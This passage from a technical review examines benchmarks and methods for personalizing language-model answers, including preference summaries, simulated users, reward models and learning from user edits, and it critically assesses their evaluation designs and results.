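In PrefEval, one sentence or one short dialogue is enough to identify the preference. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark with longer histories for 100 invented users, each with ten original preferences. RealPref expresses every original preference in four ways. The user states it directly, mentions it during a conversation, hints at it through a metaphor or a complaint, or reveals it through experiences reported over several sessions. In the last case, no single session contains the preference. For example, a user might plan a camping trip with enthusiasm, later describe a sleepless night in the tent, and later still ask about hotels.

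Each user also has three generalized preferences, which never appear in the history but can reasonably be inferred from it. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free, eco-friendly beauty products may also want eco-friendly cleaning supplies. Inferring these preferences is harder than remembering a statement because the model has to work out the reason behind a preference and apply it to a different product.

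A model judge rated answers from 1 to 5 on whether they showed awareness of the preference, whether they fitted it, and whether they were useful. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini did much better than the five other models, which included DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Scores fell as preferences were expressed less directly and as the history grew from 2,000 to 142,000 tokens. They fell again when Guo and colleagues kept the length at 142,000 tokens but moved most of the unrelated conversation to the end, so the distance between the preference and the request matters as well as total length. Each result comes from a single run.

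All the models did worse on generalized preferences than on the original ones. A reminder helped. With it, the five weaker models scored higher on generalized preferences than they had on the original ones without it, but the GPT-5 models still scored lower. The test assumes that the generalization is correct. Its designers can guarantee this only because they invented the user. A real person who buys cruelty-free cosmetics may still want the strongest bleach available. The sentence about financial terms in Irena's summary is the same kind of guess.

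RealPref also casts doubt on multiple-choice tests. If a user dislikes something and three of the four options contain it, the model can pick the odd one out without knowing anything about the user. When Guo and colleagues showed one option at a time and asked whether it was suitable, most scores moved closer to chance. PrefEval has a multiple-choice version with the same design, one option that fits and three that don't. At ten turns, models without help scored 42% to 74% on it, far above their scores when they had to write an answer. Some of that difference may come from comparing the options, but the options may also have helped the models recall the preference.

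### Preferences that change

Suppose Irena takes a bookkeeping course and tells the assistant that she now wants the proper terms. Her history then contains this statement and the older one that she is no accountant. When she asks about depreciation, a search for similar text may return either or both, because both concern accounting. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retrieval for Changing Preferences*, argue that similarity is the wrong criterion for this reason. They measure instead how much an earlier turn c helps a model to predict the right answer a to a request q:

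Sal(c) = log p(a|q, c) − log p(a|q)

If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.25 without the turn and 0.75 with it, the turn scores 1.10. A turn on the same topic that leaves the probability at 0.25 scores zero. An outdated statement that lowers it to 0.05 scores −1.61, even if its wording closely matches the request.

The formula requires the right answer, which a system has only during training. Qin and colleagues therefore use these scores to label past turns and train a language model to select the useful ones. When a request arrives, the system first narrows the history with a simpler score, which measures how much each turn raises the probability of the request itself. The trained model then selects from the remaining turns. If it selects none, the system answers from the request alone.

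The method was tested on multiple-choice questions from four benchmarks, including PrefEval and PersonaMem, which has users whose profiles change over time. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 84.9% accuracy with the method, compared with 64.1% when it received all the user's turns and 65.6% with the best competing memory system. The average doesn't isolate the benefit for changing preferences, since some questions only require recalling a stated fact. The method also trains on other questions from the same benchmarks, which may explain part of its lead.

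### Asking about preferences the user has not mentioned

None of these methods can recover a preference that doesn't appear in the history. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can find such preferences by asking. GPT-4o played a user who had one to three hidden preferences and requested something such as restaurant tips or financial advice. The assistant could ask up to ten questions, one per turn, and the user answered truthfully but volunteered little. In a second task, the assistant had to find out how the user wanted a text summarized. In a third, it played Twenty Questions, trying to identify a hidden object instead of a preference.

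Success ranged from 32% to 98%, depending on the task, the topic and the number of things to discover. The four assistants were small or older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5-7B. In one conversation, a user who avoids spicy food wanted restaurants in Mumbai. GPT-4o-mini asked about dietary restrictions in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B first asked about regions of India, dishes from Maharashtra and festivals, and didn't ask about diet until its fifth question. OPEN avoids such detours by calculating how much information each question is expected to provide, but it can ask only about features on its list, while these assistants could ask about anything.

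The success rates are probably higher than a deployed assistant would reach with the same questions. In the test, the assistant drafted an answer after each turn, and a judge with access to the hidden preferences ended the conversation as soon as a draft satisfied all of them. A deployed assistant has no such judge and must decide when it has asked enough. Real users may also tire of questions or give answers that turn out to be wrong.

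### Four kinds of failure and what a summary does about them

A model can fail these tests by not retrieving a preference, retrieving it but not applying it, applying it where it is irrelevant, or following one that is out of date. A standing summary, which stays in the prompt for every request, affects each of these failures differently.

Retrieval failures are the easiest for a summary to fix, because the system no longer has to search a long history. The preference's position still matters, though. Zhao and colleagues put the preference in the first turn, and models soon stopped following it. In a separate 100-turn test, models followed it least when it was in the middle. A summary in the system prompt also ends up far from the latest request in a long conversation, so placing it beside the request, as POPI does, may be safer. A summary doesn't help if the summarizer missed the preference,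 which could easily happen with the incidental remarks in *Know It, Act on It*.

A summary can also help when a model recalls a preference but doesn't apply it. The line in Irena's prompt telling the generator to suit its answer to her works much like PrefEval's reminder. Wording probably matters too, since a model given "has a peanut allergy" must infer what to avoid, which "never suggest dishes with peanuts" states directly. Neither a reminder nor direct wording guarantees a good answer, since models in PrefEval sometimes stated the preference correctly and then recommended something that violated it.

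Applying preferences where they don't belong is the failure that a standing summary is most likely to worsen. Irena wants concrete examples with amounts when she asks about depreciation, but not in a birthday poem for her sister, and the summary is in the prompt both times. PrefEval, RealPref and the Act test can't detect this problem because the preference should affect every request in them. A model that mentioned a peanut allergy in every answer would lose no points. Qin and colleagues addressed the problem directly by including an option to answer without memory, but their average accuracy doesn't show how much it helped. A summary could instead state when each preference applies, though this would make it longer.

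How well a summary handles outdated preferences depends on whether the system rewrites it. If the system computes the summary once and reuses it, every request will include the statement that Irena has no accounting background, even long after her course, whereas a search might also return her newer statement. A summarizer that reads both statements in order can drop the old one, so the generator doesn't have to choose between them. Models can sometimes make that choice without help. When Zhao and colleagues put a conflicting preference earlier in the conversation, three of four models followed the later one more often than when the earlier preference was unrelated. The researchers suggest that two statements on the same topic draw more attention to it. Their test didn't include a summary containing only the old preference.

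### Why written test preferences favour methods that use statements

All these benchmarks start from a preference already written down, usually by a language model. The researchers then generate the conversation from that sentence and score the answer against it. A short text could therefore always tell the answering model everything the judge checks for, and a preference summary can match that text exactly. Such a text may not exist for a real user, who may like long answers only on some days, or recognize a good explanation without being able to say what makes it good.

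Zhao and colleagues made the preferences clearer still by discarding requests that contradicted them or lacked the information needed for an answer. Many of their users also speak in absolutes, such as refusing to drive anything but an electric car or always avoiding floral patterns. A judge can easily check whether an answer breaks such a rule, but would find it much harder to check whether an answer is slightly too formal for a particular person.

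Even the choices in PrefEval follow from a written sentence stating the preference. The user always takes the one option that fits it and rejects the other three, whereas real people sometimes choose things that don't match their usual preferences. Some of the dialogues also give the reason for a choice, as when a user turns down restaurants because they seem too spicy. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a choice doesn't always identify the preference behind it. A real player might pick *Horizon Zero Dawn* for its open world and have no objection to pixel art, but the benchmark would still count recommending a pixel-art game as a mistake.

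High scores on these tests show that a model can remember a clearly stated preference through a long conversation and act on it, but not that what people write about themselves predicts which answers they will like. Testing that requires ratings from real users. The tests also don't measure what choices can reveal beyond statements, such as how strongly someone holds a preference or which of two conflicting preferences matters more. A rule like "never recommend documentaries" is all-or-nothing, so a method that learns finely graded weights from choices has no advantage on these tests.

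## Simulated-user experiments on summarizing choices

In their tests of POPI, Chen and colleagues mostly give the summarizer preference pairs without a statement of what the user wants. The users are still simulated. In three of the four datasets, a written persona determines their choices, so the summarizer has to recover enough of that persona from the pairs to be useful.

### How the simulated users choose

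Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) created these three datasets for *FSPO*. In ELIX, users want science explained at one of five education levels. In Review, they want reviews of films, series or books with a certain sentiment or length. In Roleplay, users with detailed personas ask open-ended questions.

A short persona often gives no reason to prefer one answer to another, so Singh and colleagues had a language model extend it step by step. One persona began as a 22-year-old woman from Asia who enjoys local festivals. When asked about starting a career in digital marketing, one answer recommended practical work for small businesses and another recommended a personal website, and the persona gave no reason to prefer either. The model therefore added that she prefers hands-on experiences and contact with local communities. After many such questions, a persona settles most choices. Singh and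 colleagues found this consistency crucial for training models that also work for real people, but it probably makes the simulated users more predictable than real ones.

Chen and colleagues trained POPI on 20,000 users per dataset and tested it on other users. The summarizer received four preference pairs per user in ELIX and Review and eight in Roleplay. Singh and colleagues point out that N choices between two options can distinguish at most 2^N kinds of user. Four choices allow 16 patterns, enough in principle for ELIX's five education levels. Eight choices allow 256, while Singh and colleagues' own experiments used up to 1,500 synthetic users. ELIX is also easier because its test users, though new, have the same five education levels as the training users, so a summarizer can do well by learning to sort people into five groups.

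### Trained summaries with an unchanged generator

A small model, Llama 3.2 3B, wrote both the summaries and the answers. GPT-4o judged each method's answers against answers the same model wrote without user information, so raw pairs and summaries were never compared directly with each other. The table gives win rates, with the average number of tokens added to the prompt in brackets.

| Added to the prompt | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
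|---|---|---|---|
| Raw preference pairs | 49.3% (3,175) | 53.5% (3,049) | 35.3% (3,021) |
| Summary before training | 47.4% (536) | 57.7% (535) | 39.4% (529) |
| Summary after training | 63.8% (53) | 81.0% (321) | 55.4% (200) |

Each win rate has a margin of error of about 5 points, and the trained summaries lead by more than that on all three datasets. The margins account only for the choice of test items. Chen and colleagues trained each method once, so the results don't show how much the win rates would vary between training runs.

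Chen and colleagues tested whether the trained summaries help a small generator on ELIX simply because they are short. They asked the untrained summarizer for short summaries, which averaged 79 tokens and won 47.5% of comparisons, practically the same as its long ones, so the trained summaries' advantage must come mainly from their content. The trained summaries also consist almost entirely of common English words, so they are unlikely to work by steering the generator with gibberish. Letting the summarizer read the request as well raised the win rate only to 66.4%, within the margin of error, so writing one summary for all requests seems to lose little for these users.

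Chen and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs the simulated users had already judged. A pair counts as correct if the added text shifts the generator's probabilities towards the preferred response. Suppose the generator gives the textbook definition a log-probability 12 higher than Irena's oven example without a summary, but only 9 higher with her summary. The pair counts as correct, although the textbook definition is still more probable. On this measure, trained summaries scored 71.5% on ELIX and 91.8% on Review, but only 54.8% on Roleplay, where raw pairs scored 53.1% and untrained summaries 53.3%.

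One example suggests why the gain on Roleplay is so small. The hidden persona is a 50-year-old Romanian civil engineer who cares about sustainability and likes detailed information. The trained summary begins, "I can answer questions and provide information on a wide range of topics." It describes an assistant instead of the user, and the resulting answer gives general advice on mental health. Chen and colleagues explain that when choices reveal little about the user, the penalty for drifting from the original model pushes the summarizer back toward that model's usual output. If many Roleplay summaries look like this, their 55.4% win rate may come more from a general effect on the answers than from personalization.

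### Using the summaries with other models

Chen and colleagues then gave the same summaries to eight models that had played no part in training. On average, trained summaries won 70.8% of comparisons on ELIX, 79.9% on Review and 52.6% on Roleplay, outperforming raw pairs and untrained summaries on all three. On ELIX, they also outperformed summaries from an untrained 90-billion-parameter model, which averaged 64.0%.

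Three of the eight models belong to the Llama 3.2 family, like the generator used in training. Averaging the published win rates separately for these three and for the other five gives a less uniform result:

| Dataset | Generators | Raw pairs | Untrained summary | Trained summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELIX | Llama | 47% | 39% | 62% |
| ELIX | Others | 73% | 66% | 76% |
| Review | Llama | 58% | 52% | 80% |
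| Review | Others | 66% | 56% | 80% |
| Roleplay | Llama | 31% | 31% | 52% |
| Roleplay | Others | 50% | 57% | 53% |

Outside the Llama family, the trained summaries keep a clear lead only on Review. On Roleplay the untrained summaries did better. On ELIX the trained summaries are 3 or 4 points ahead of raw pairs, though DeepSeek-R1 won 79% with raw pairs and 71% with trained summaries. This fits the argument about usable information, since a generator that can work out a preference from examples has less need to be told it. Summaries are still useful for saving tokens, as even on Review the raw pairs take up nearly ten times as many.

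Results for individual models also vary widely. On Roleplay, Claude Sonnet 4 won 14% of comparisons with raw pairs, while Mistral Large won 70%. With at most 200 comparisons per model, each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, far too small to explain the difference.

The eight models all date from 2025 or earlier. *Learning Preference Adaptation for Large Language Model Personalization via Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a related test with newer models, including DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5-mini. Its method, AlignXada, refines a general preference profile for each task. The refined profiles did better than the originals in 33 of 39 combinations of task and model. Across all 39, they scored 3.8 points higher on average and kept only 23% of the tokens. Condensing a profile can therefore still help recent models. But the best form of the profile depended on both the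 task and the model, which weakens the case for using one summary everywhere.

Transfer also depends on how the summarizer learned: in the co-training experiment, the summaries won only 17% of comparisons with the original generator.

### When the generator is trained as well

POPI's optional second stage trains the generator to use the summaries. Chen and colleagues compared the resulting generator with ones trained on raw pairs, on summaries from an untrained summarizer, and on user embeddings from two earlier methods, LoRe and PAL. Each embedding takes up one token in the prompt. The win rates still compare each generator with the untrained generator given no user information.

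| Input to the trained generator | ELIX | Review | Roleplay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw preference pairs | 56.1% | 89.5% | 38.7% |
| Untrained summary | 40.4% | 65.2% | 53.5% |
| LoRe embedding | 51.0% | 67.8% | 65.3% |
| PAL embedding, version A | 51.3% | 78.7% | 28.4% |
| PAL embedding, version B | 51.7% | 78.4% | 33.0% |
| POPI summary | 64.0% | 88.1% | 70.1% |

Raw pairs and POPI's summaries score almost the same on Review. On Roleplay, LoRe comes within 5 points of POPI, and their margins of error overlap slightly. The comparison may also understate how well the embeddings work, because LoRe and PAL normally personalize a reward model, and Chen and colleagues adapted them to provide input to a generator.

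Training the generator raised POPI's win rate on Roleplay from 55.4% to 70.1%, although the summaries stayed the same. The generator may have learned to use them better. It may also have learned from 20,000 examples what most Roleplay users like. The generator trained with LoRe may have done the same. Without a pooled baseline, the results can't separate the two explanations.

Training helped more with ranking existing responses than with writing new ones. On ELIX, POPI's accuracy rose from 71.5% to 80.1%, while its win rate barely changed. On Roleplay, LoRe and both versions of PAL reached nearly the same accuracy, about 67%, yet LoRe won more than twice as many comparisons as PAL's version A. A method can therefore learn to identify the preferred response in a pair and still make the generator write worse answers.

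Embedding methods have developed since. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs*, compute a user's numbers z from a few interactions, or even one, without further training for that user. The numbers change the model's weights by

ΔW = B · diag(z) · A

All users share the matrices A and B, which define a limited set of directions in which the weights can move. Each number in z sets how far the weights move in one direction for this user. New users therefore don't need separate training, though the other drawbacks of embeddings remain. The same paper reports that a human-written preference description substantially improved a frozen model, so text and embeddings may both bring out behaviour that the model has already learned.

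### Described attributes and choices in AlignX

POPI's fourth dataset, AlignX, has four versions. One provides a description of the user's attributes, one the user's choices, one the user's own posts, and one a mix of all three. Few benchmarks test the same methods on attributes and choices separately. In *From 1,000,000 Users to Every User*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2025) built AlignX mainly from Reddit discussions. The table gives accuracy with the raw evidence first, then with POPI's summary.

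| Evidence about the user | Frozen generator | Trained generator |
|---|---|---|
| Description of attributes | 58.3% / 60.4% | 92.5% / 90.4% |
| Pairs of responses | 49.3% / 50.2% | 56.0% / 52.5% |
| User's own posts | 49.1% / 50.9% | 57.4% / 54.5% |
| Mixture | 51.9% / 54.6% | 74.6% / 71.1% |

Taken at face value, the first two rows suggest that a few sentences about a person are far more useful than a record of their choices. Li and colleagues found a similar gap with their own model, which scored 91.4% with descriptions and 58.5% with behaviour, and concluded that behaviour is harder to learn from.

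The way they made the labels undermines that conclusion. No Reddit user chose between the responses. A language model rated each reply to a post on 90 dimensions, such as agreeableness and style of communication. A program grouped replies with similar ratings, drew two from different groups, and designated one as preferred. Only then did Li and colleagues construct a user to go with the pair:

- For the description, a language model compared the two test responses and wrote a profile of someone who would prefer the first.
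- For the choices, a program searched other discussions for pairs in which the preferred and rejected replies had ratings similar to those in the test pair. It kept 16, and the test used four of them.
- For the posts, it searched for replies with ratings similar to those of the preferred response.

In the paper's example, a parent asks for advice about a daughter with learning difficulties. One reply is curt and tells the parent to get professional help, while the other is warm and encouraging. The curt reply counts as preferred, and the matching description is of a young executive with low agreeableness who prefers direct communication. This description reveals which reply is preferred because its writer could see both. The evidence from choices is much less closely tied to the test pair. The two must agree on at least one of the 90 dimensions, and the four pairs in the test may not make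 clear which one.

The gap between 92.5% and 56.0% therefore measures how directly each kind of evidence encodes the label. AlignX contains neither these users' own descriptions of themselves nor their own choices, so the gap doesn't show that people's self-descriptions predict their preferences better than their choices do.

Li and colleagues also gave their model the correct preference on each dimension instead of having it infer them from the evidence. Accuracy on the mixture rose from 71.1% to 91.4%, and they concluded that inference is the main bottleneck. But the correct preferences came from comparing the two test responses, so this result too is an upper limit, reached by a model that was given the answer. Better inference from four loosely matched pairs might raise accuracy much less.

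AlignX is still useful for comparing methods that receive the same evidence. With a frozen generator, POPI's summaries gave slightly higher accuracy than the raw evidence in all four versions. With a trained generator, the raw evidence gave higher accuracy in all four, though the margins of error overlap for posts. The description averages 105 tokens and POPI's summary of it averages 188, so summarizing it makes the prompt longer and, with a trained generator, lowers accuracy.

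Chen and colleagues also tried starting from a list of the user's preferences on the 90 dimensions. For the mixture, POPI cut the list from about 260 tokens to 91 and raised a frozen generator's accuracy from 52.0% to 56.6%. A trained generator was again more accurate with the original list (74.4%) than with the summary (69.5%). Written summaries seem most useful when a developer can't train the generator, such as a commercial model accessed over the internet.

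### Summaries for a reward model

*Learning to Summarize User Information for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) presents a method called PLUS. It trains a summarizer and gives the summaries to a Bradley–Terry reward model, which scores responses, rather than to a model that writes them.

Training alternates between the two models. The reward model learns to predict choices from the current summaries, and then the summarizer learns to write summaries that help the updated reward model predict those choices. POPI avoids this back-and-forth by training in two stages.

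Unlike Chen and colleagues, Nam and colleagues include a pooled model. The table gives the share of choices each method predicted correctly with a half-billion-parameter reward model. In Pets, half the users prefer to talk about dogs and half about cats. Each UltraFeedback user values either one of two qualities in an answer, such as honesty, or some combination of four. PRISM contains real people's choices.

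| Information about the user | Pets | UltraFeedback, two qualities | UltraFeedback, four qualities | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (pooled model) | 44.2% | 58.1% | 53.5% | 59.8% |
| Past examples in the prompt | 100% | 59.6% | 57.2% | 60.1% |
| User embedding (VPL) | 100% | 58.4% | 54.2% | 60.4% |
| Untrained summary | 96.2% | 59.9% | 56.9% | – |
| PLUS summary | 99.8% | 69.4% | 62.1% | 62.9% |
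| True preference in words | 100% | 69.1% | 70.6% | – |

With two qualities, PLUS does as well as a reward model that receives the user's true preference in words. With four, it scores more than 8 points lower than that model. PLUS leads the pooled model by about 11 points with two qualities, but by only 3 for the real people in PRISM. Part of this difference arises because the UltraFeedback tests leave out pairs on which all users agree, which are the pairs a pooled model predicts best. The PRISM figure also covers only people whose earlier conversations were in the training data. For new people, PLUS and the other personalized reward models predicted poorly.

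Nam and colleagues also tested a kind of generalization that ELIX can't measure. They trained on users who prefer cats or dogs, then tested on users who prefer birds or rabbits. PLUS correctly predicted 93.7% of choices, compared with 72.5% for past examples in the prompt and 44.8% for the embedding. Summaries from an untrained summarizer reached 85.8%, so a large part of this robustness may come from describing preferences in words. A summarizer can write that a user prefers rabbits even if no user in its training data did, whereas an embedding trained on cat and dog lovers may be unable to represent that preference.

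Training both the summarizer and the reward model mattered on UltraFeedback. When only the summarizer was trained, the reward model predicted 42% to 54% of choices correctly, about as well as guessing. POPI improves results even with a fixed generator, probably because its generator is a chat model that already follows written instructions, whereas a reward model first has to learn how a description should affect its scores.

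PLUS summaries seem to work with other models despite the joint training. For 308 PRISM participants who were not in the training data, GPT-4o's answers with a summary beat its ordinary answers in 72% of comparisons. This doesn't contradict POPI's 17%, since the models and tests differ, but it shows that joint training need not produce summaries that only the jointly trained model can use. No participant read these answers. Another reward model judged them using participants' survey responses about the qualities they value, so the 72% measures agreement with self-reports and is only indirect evidence of satisfaction. When the task was instead to predict which response a participant had chosen, PLUS summaries improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 19.5% but the newer GPT-4.1's by only 2.9%.

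### Describing the person behind the choices

FSPO, by Singh and colleagues, has an optional step in which the model reads a few of the user's preference pairs, writes a description of the user, and then answers the request using both the pairs and the description. Training rewards whichever of two descriptions is closer in meaning to the persona behind the choices, whereas POPI and PLUS reward a summary for predicting choices.

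Such a reward should discourage phrases like the one about lacking technical accuracy in POPI's summary for the preteen, since the persona gives only the user's age group. However, it requires a correct persona for comparison, and only invented users have one. Because the generator still receives the pairs, the description neither shortens the prompt nor gives the user full control. If Irena deleted the sentence about financial terms, the model could still infer that dislike from her choices.

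FSPO's answers beat those of an unpersonalized model in an average of 87% of comparisons for synthetic users, and in 70% of comparisons in a study with real people. The 87% can't be compared with POPI's win rates because FSPO trains its generator and the two papers tested different models.

Other methods infer a persona without checking it against a true one. Balepur and colleagues' model infers personas from a single pair, so they describe possible readers rather than any one user. *P-GenRM* turns a user's preference signals into a persona and a set of scoring rules for a reward model. It also groups similar users and draws on their preferences, which helps when someone has made few choices. The method improved results on benchmarks for personalized reward models by about 2.3% on average, and combining several sets of scoring rules added about 3%. If a written summary included these borrowed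 preferences, though, the user might find other people's tastes in it.

Summaries written by models trained for prediction can also contain invented details. *RLPF* (2024), an earlier method for recommendation, rewards a summary for helping a model predict what a user will do next. Before training, some summaries mentioned popular films, such as *The Godfather*, that were not in the user's history. Training made the summaries more coherent and useful, including for a model that had not supplied the reward, but they still occasionally contained invented details.

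## Experiments on learning from users' corrections

A summarizer has to infer why a user picked one of two answers. A correction leaves less to infer, because it shows which words the user removed and what they wrote instead. People also correct drafts for their own purposes, so collecting this evidence takes no extra time from them. Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER, their method for turning edits into written preferences, in a setting they call PRELUDE.

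### One edit through CIPHER

PRELUDE runs in rounds. In each round the user supplies a document to summarize or notes for an email, the assistant writes a draft, and the user edits it. The cost of the round is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited version. The assistant's task is to keep the total cost low. CIPHER handles each round as follows:

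1. It converts the new document or notes into an embedding and finds the most similar ones from earlier rounds (one or five of them in the tests).
2. A language model merges the preferences stored with those earlier items into one short phrase.
3. The model writes the draft with that phrase in the prompt.
4. The user edits the draft or leaves it alone.
5. If the edit exceeds a set tolerance, the model compares the two versions and writes a phrase that explains the changes. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the phrase it used for the draft.
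6. CIPHER stores the phrase with the new embedding.

Suppose the draft of Irena's letter to her flour supplier reads, "I hope you are well. Please deliver twenty sacks on Monday." She deletes the first sentence. If each word and full stop is one token, the edit distance is 6. The model might explain the edit as "direct, no opening pleasantries", and CIPHER stores this phrase with the embedding of the supplier letter. A week later Irena orders butter from a dairy. CIPHER finds the flour letter and adds its phrase to the prompt, and the new draft begins with the order. She sends it unchanged, so CIPHER stores the same phrase again with the dairy letter. When she writes to her sister, the search should return earlier family letters, which would keep the phrase out of the prompt.

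CIPHER skips the explanation for small edits because a model comparing two nearly identical texts would infer that the user has no preference. It therefore treats an unedited draft as a success.

### What 200 rounds of editing cost

GPT-4 wrote the drafts, inferred the preferences and simulated the user. The user's preference depended on the document's source, which the assistant was never told. There were five sources for summaries and four for emails. The table shows the total cost for the best variant of each method over 200 rounds, averaged over three runs.

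| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, from the first five edits | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, from all edits so far | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Five similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| True preference supplied | 6,573 | 1,851 |

In the last row, the assistant received the exact description that guided the simulated user's edits. A perfect written description would therefore save 86% of the editing in summaries and 94% in emails. CIPHER achieved 37% of that saving in summaries and 78% in emails.

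Real users could rarely supply such a statement, because it would have to cover every kind of document. But when users can say what they want, the comparison gives no reason to rely on edits instead. Someone who knows they want bullet points for encyclopedia articles would do better to say so than to wait for the assistant to infer it from their edits.

### Preferences that depend on the document

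Both methods that learned a single preference did worse on summaries than no learning. The simulated user wanted news told as a story for young children, Reddit posts retold in the second person, and Wikipedia pages cut to bullet points, and no short phrase fits all three. If a method learns "playful storytelling", the user has to rewrite a playful summary of a Wikipedia page almost completely, but might have kept parts of a neutral one. Gao and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Learning a single preference helped with email, probably because the four email preferences conflict less and a short, clear message would suit most of them.

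This result is stronger evidence against using a single phrase than against using a single summary. Gao and colleagues prompted for the user's "generic preference" in "a short phrase", which left little room for conditions. They didn't test a longer summary, which could have given a style for each kind of document. GPT-4 could probably have recognized the kind from the text.

CIPHER's search does not explain all of its success either. In summarization, 76% of the documents that the best variant retrieved came from the same source as the new one. In email the share was only 25% to 27%, about the same as the 25% expected from random picks among four equally common sources. CIPHER's emails still needed far less editing than those from the methods with a single preference, so the difference must have another cause. It may help to infer a preference from one edit at a time instead of from a long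 record, or to keep phrases that have already led to acceptable drafts.

Most of the failures in summarization occurred when the model tried to explain an edit. It often missed the change to the second person, for example. Merging lost more detail, since the model tended to choose "narrative" when only some of the retrieved phrases included "second-person narrative". Some phrases also contained preferences the user didn't have. For paper abstracts, the simulated user wanted simple English in the style of a tweet, with emojis. CIPHER learned the preference for emojis by round 20, but its phrases for abstracts in rounds 20, 111 and 193 all included bullet points.

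Gao and colleagues also ran two small checks with people. Seven evaluators from their personal network compared 15 pairs of summaries. By majority vote, they preferred CIPHER's summary to the one based on past edits in 73.3% of pairs. Against summaries written with the true preference, CIPHER's reported win rate was 23.7%, although the nearest rates that 15 majority votes can give are 20% and 26.7%. Separately, three people edited 20 summaries. The total edit distance averaged 211 for CIPHER's summaries and 98 for those written with the true preference. Participants in both checks applied a preference they were given, so neither check shows whether CIPHER can learn people's own preferences.

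### When the draft influences the correction

The bullet points may have survived because the simulated user worked from drafts that already contained them. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this problem with a summary of an article about hot dogs. The assistant wrongly assumes that the user likes a question-and-answer format and drafts the summary that way. The simulated user, who wants a text for young children, simplifies the words but keeps the questions. When the same user writes the summary from scratch, it has no questions. Learning from the edited version would therefore reinforce the assistant's mistake.

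They also object to edit distance as a measure. Two haiku about hot dogs, written from the same instruction, were 17 edits apart, while one of them was 16 edits from an ordinary sentence. The simulated user's yes-or-no check is also crude, since a draft that satisfies 65% of the preference may pass, leaving the assistant nothing to learn from.

Their own benchmark, PLUME, therefore replaces edits with writing samples. The user and the assistant each write the text independently, and the assistant learns by comparing the two versions. Their method, PROSE, writes a draft using the current description of the user's preferences. A model compares the draft with the user's text, revises the description, and writes again, up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into separate preferences, checks each against the user's other texts, and drops those with too little support. In one case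 this removed "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one article.

The table shows how well the resulting texts matched the user's true preferences, on a scale from −2 to 2. GPT-4o simulated the user and judged the texts. The scores are averages over four writing models, with five samples from each user.

| Added to the prompt | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −1.00 |
| CIPHER's description, one retrieved example | 0.14 |
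| Description from one comparison, with PROSE's instructions | 0.74 |
| PROSE's full description | 1.07 |
| The user's own texts | 1.37 |
| PROSE's description and the user's texts | 1.49 |
| True preferences | 1.83 |

Almost two-thirds of PROSE's lead over CIPHER came from better-worded instructions to the model. Repeated revision accounted for most of the rest, and checking against other texts added little. On average, the user's own texts worked better than any inferred description, though PROSE matched them when GPT-4o was the writing model. The descriptions conveyed tone better than the texts did but were worse at conveying a format, such as that of a tweet. They also needed only about a tenth as many tokens in the prompt.

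Although PROSE had a better score, its descriptions were only slightly more accurate than CIPHER's. When a judge compared the descriptions with the true preferences on a scale from 0 to 4, PROSE scored 1.49 and CIPHER's better variant 1.46. This matters if users are supposed to read and correct the descriptions. The order of the lines can also affect the results. In an earlier version of PROSE, sorting the preferences by length lowered performance by 11%.

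In a check, 16 people preferred texts based on both PROSE's description and the user's samples to texts based on samples alone in 69.4% of comparisons, and to CIPHER's texts in 91.8%. The second figure is partly due to the samples, which CIPHER's prompts didn't include. The preferences were still invented, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues chose ones that a model wouldn't follow by default, such as blatant sarcasm or the style of old-timey radio. These are probably easier to detect than a real person's taste.

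### The same task with people and with GPT-4o

Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested whether results from simulated editors hold for people. They compared three ways of summarizing Wikipedia articles:

- The baseline learned nothing from edits.
- The examples method put up to five earlier drafts and their edited versions in the prompt.
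- The running-list method kept a written list of preferences and updated it after each edit, much like CIPHER but without the search for similar documents.

In the simulation, GPT-4o edited summaries of 20 articles for one of four audiences. In the human experiment, participants edited ten summaries for either children watching television or busy managers. Of the 76 people recruited, 64 finished. Gröner and Chiou excluded 18 who took less than five minutes and 16 who left the first summary unchanged, leaving 30 participants in groups of 8 to 13.

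With GPT-4o as the editor, both learning methods outperformed the baseline after a single edit and then stopped improving. With people as editors, neither the baseline nor the examples method improved significantly between the first summary and the last. The running list method did, but everyone in that group seemed to have edited mainly by cutting sentences. This method also had longer loading times, and more participants dropped out or were excluded for carelessness, so those who remained may have been content with small changes. Gröner and Chiou conclude that the learning methods gave people no benefit.

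That conclusion is too strong for groups this small, since a moderate improvement could easily go undetected. The experiment also used simple versions of the methods, and participants wrote for an assigned audience rather than to suit themselves. The difference between human and simulated editing is clearer. For the children's audience, texts edited by people averaged 88 tokens, while those edited by GPT-4o averaged 157. People made lighter and less consistent changes, while GPT-4o's style was more extreme and therefore easier to infer. PRELUDE and PLUME rely on simulated users of this kind, so their results probably overstate how quickly an assistant would learn from a real person.

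Participants also rated each draft from 0 to 100 before editing it. The correlation between ratings and edit distance was only −0.32, so a large edit was a weak sign of dissatisfaction, and reducing the amount of editing won't necessarily make users much happier.

### Learning from partial edits

Someone who cuts two sentences from a draft and sends the rest hasn't necessarily approved what remains. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) analyse what a system can learn from such edits. They fine-tune the model instead of writing a summary, but face the same problem. The edited text can serve as an example to imitate, the draft and the edited version as a preference pair for DPO, and the size of the edit as a cost for reinforcement learning.

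Imitation works well only if users edit thoroughly. Let γ be the smallest probability that a user turns a draft straight into their ideal text. Under Misra and colleagues' assumptions about how people edit,

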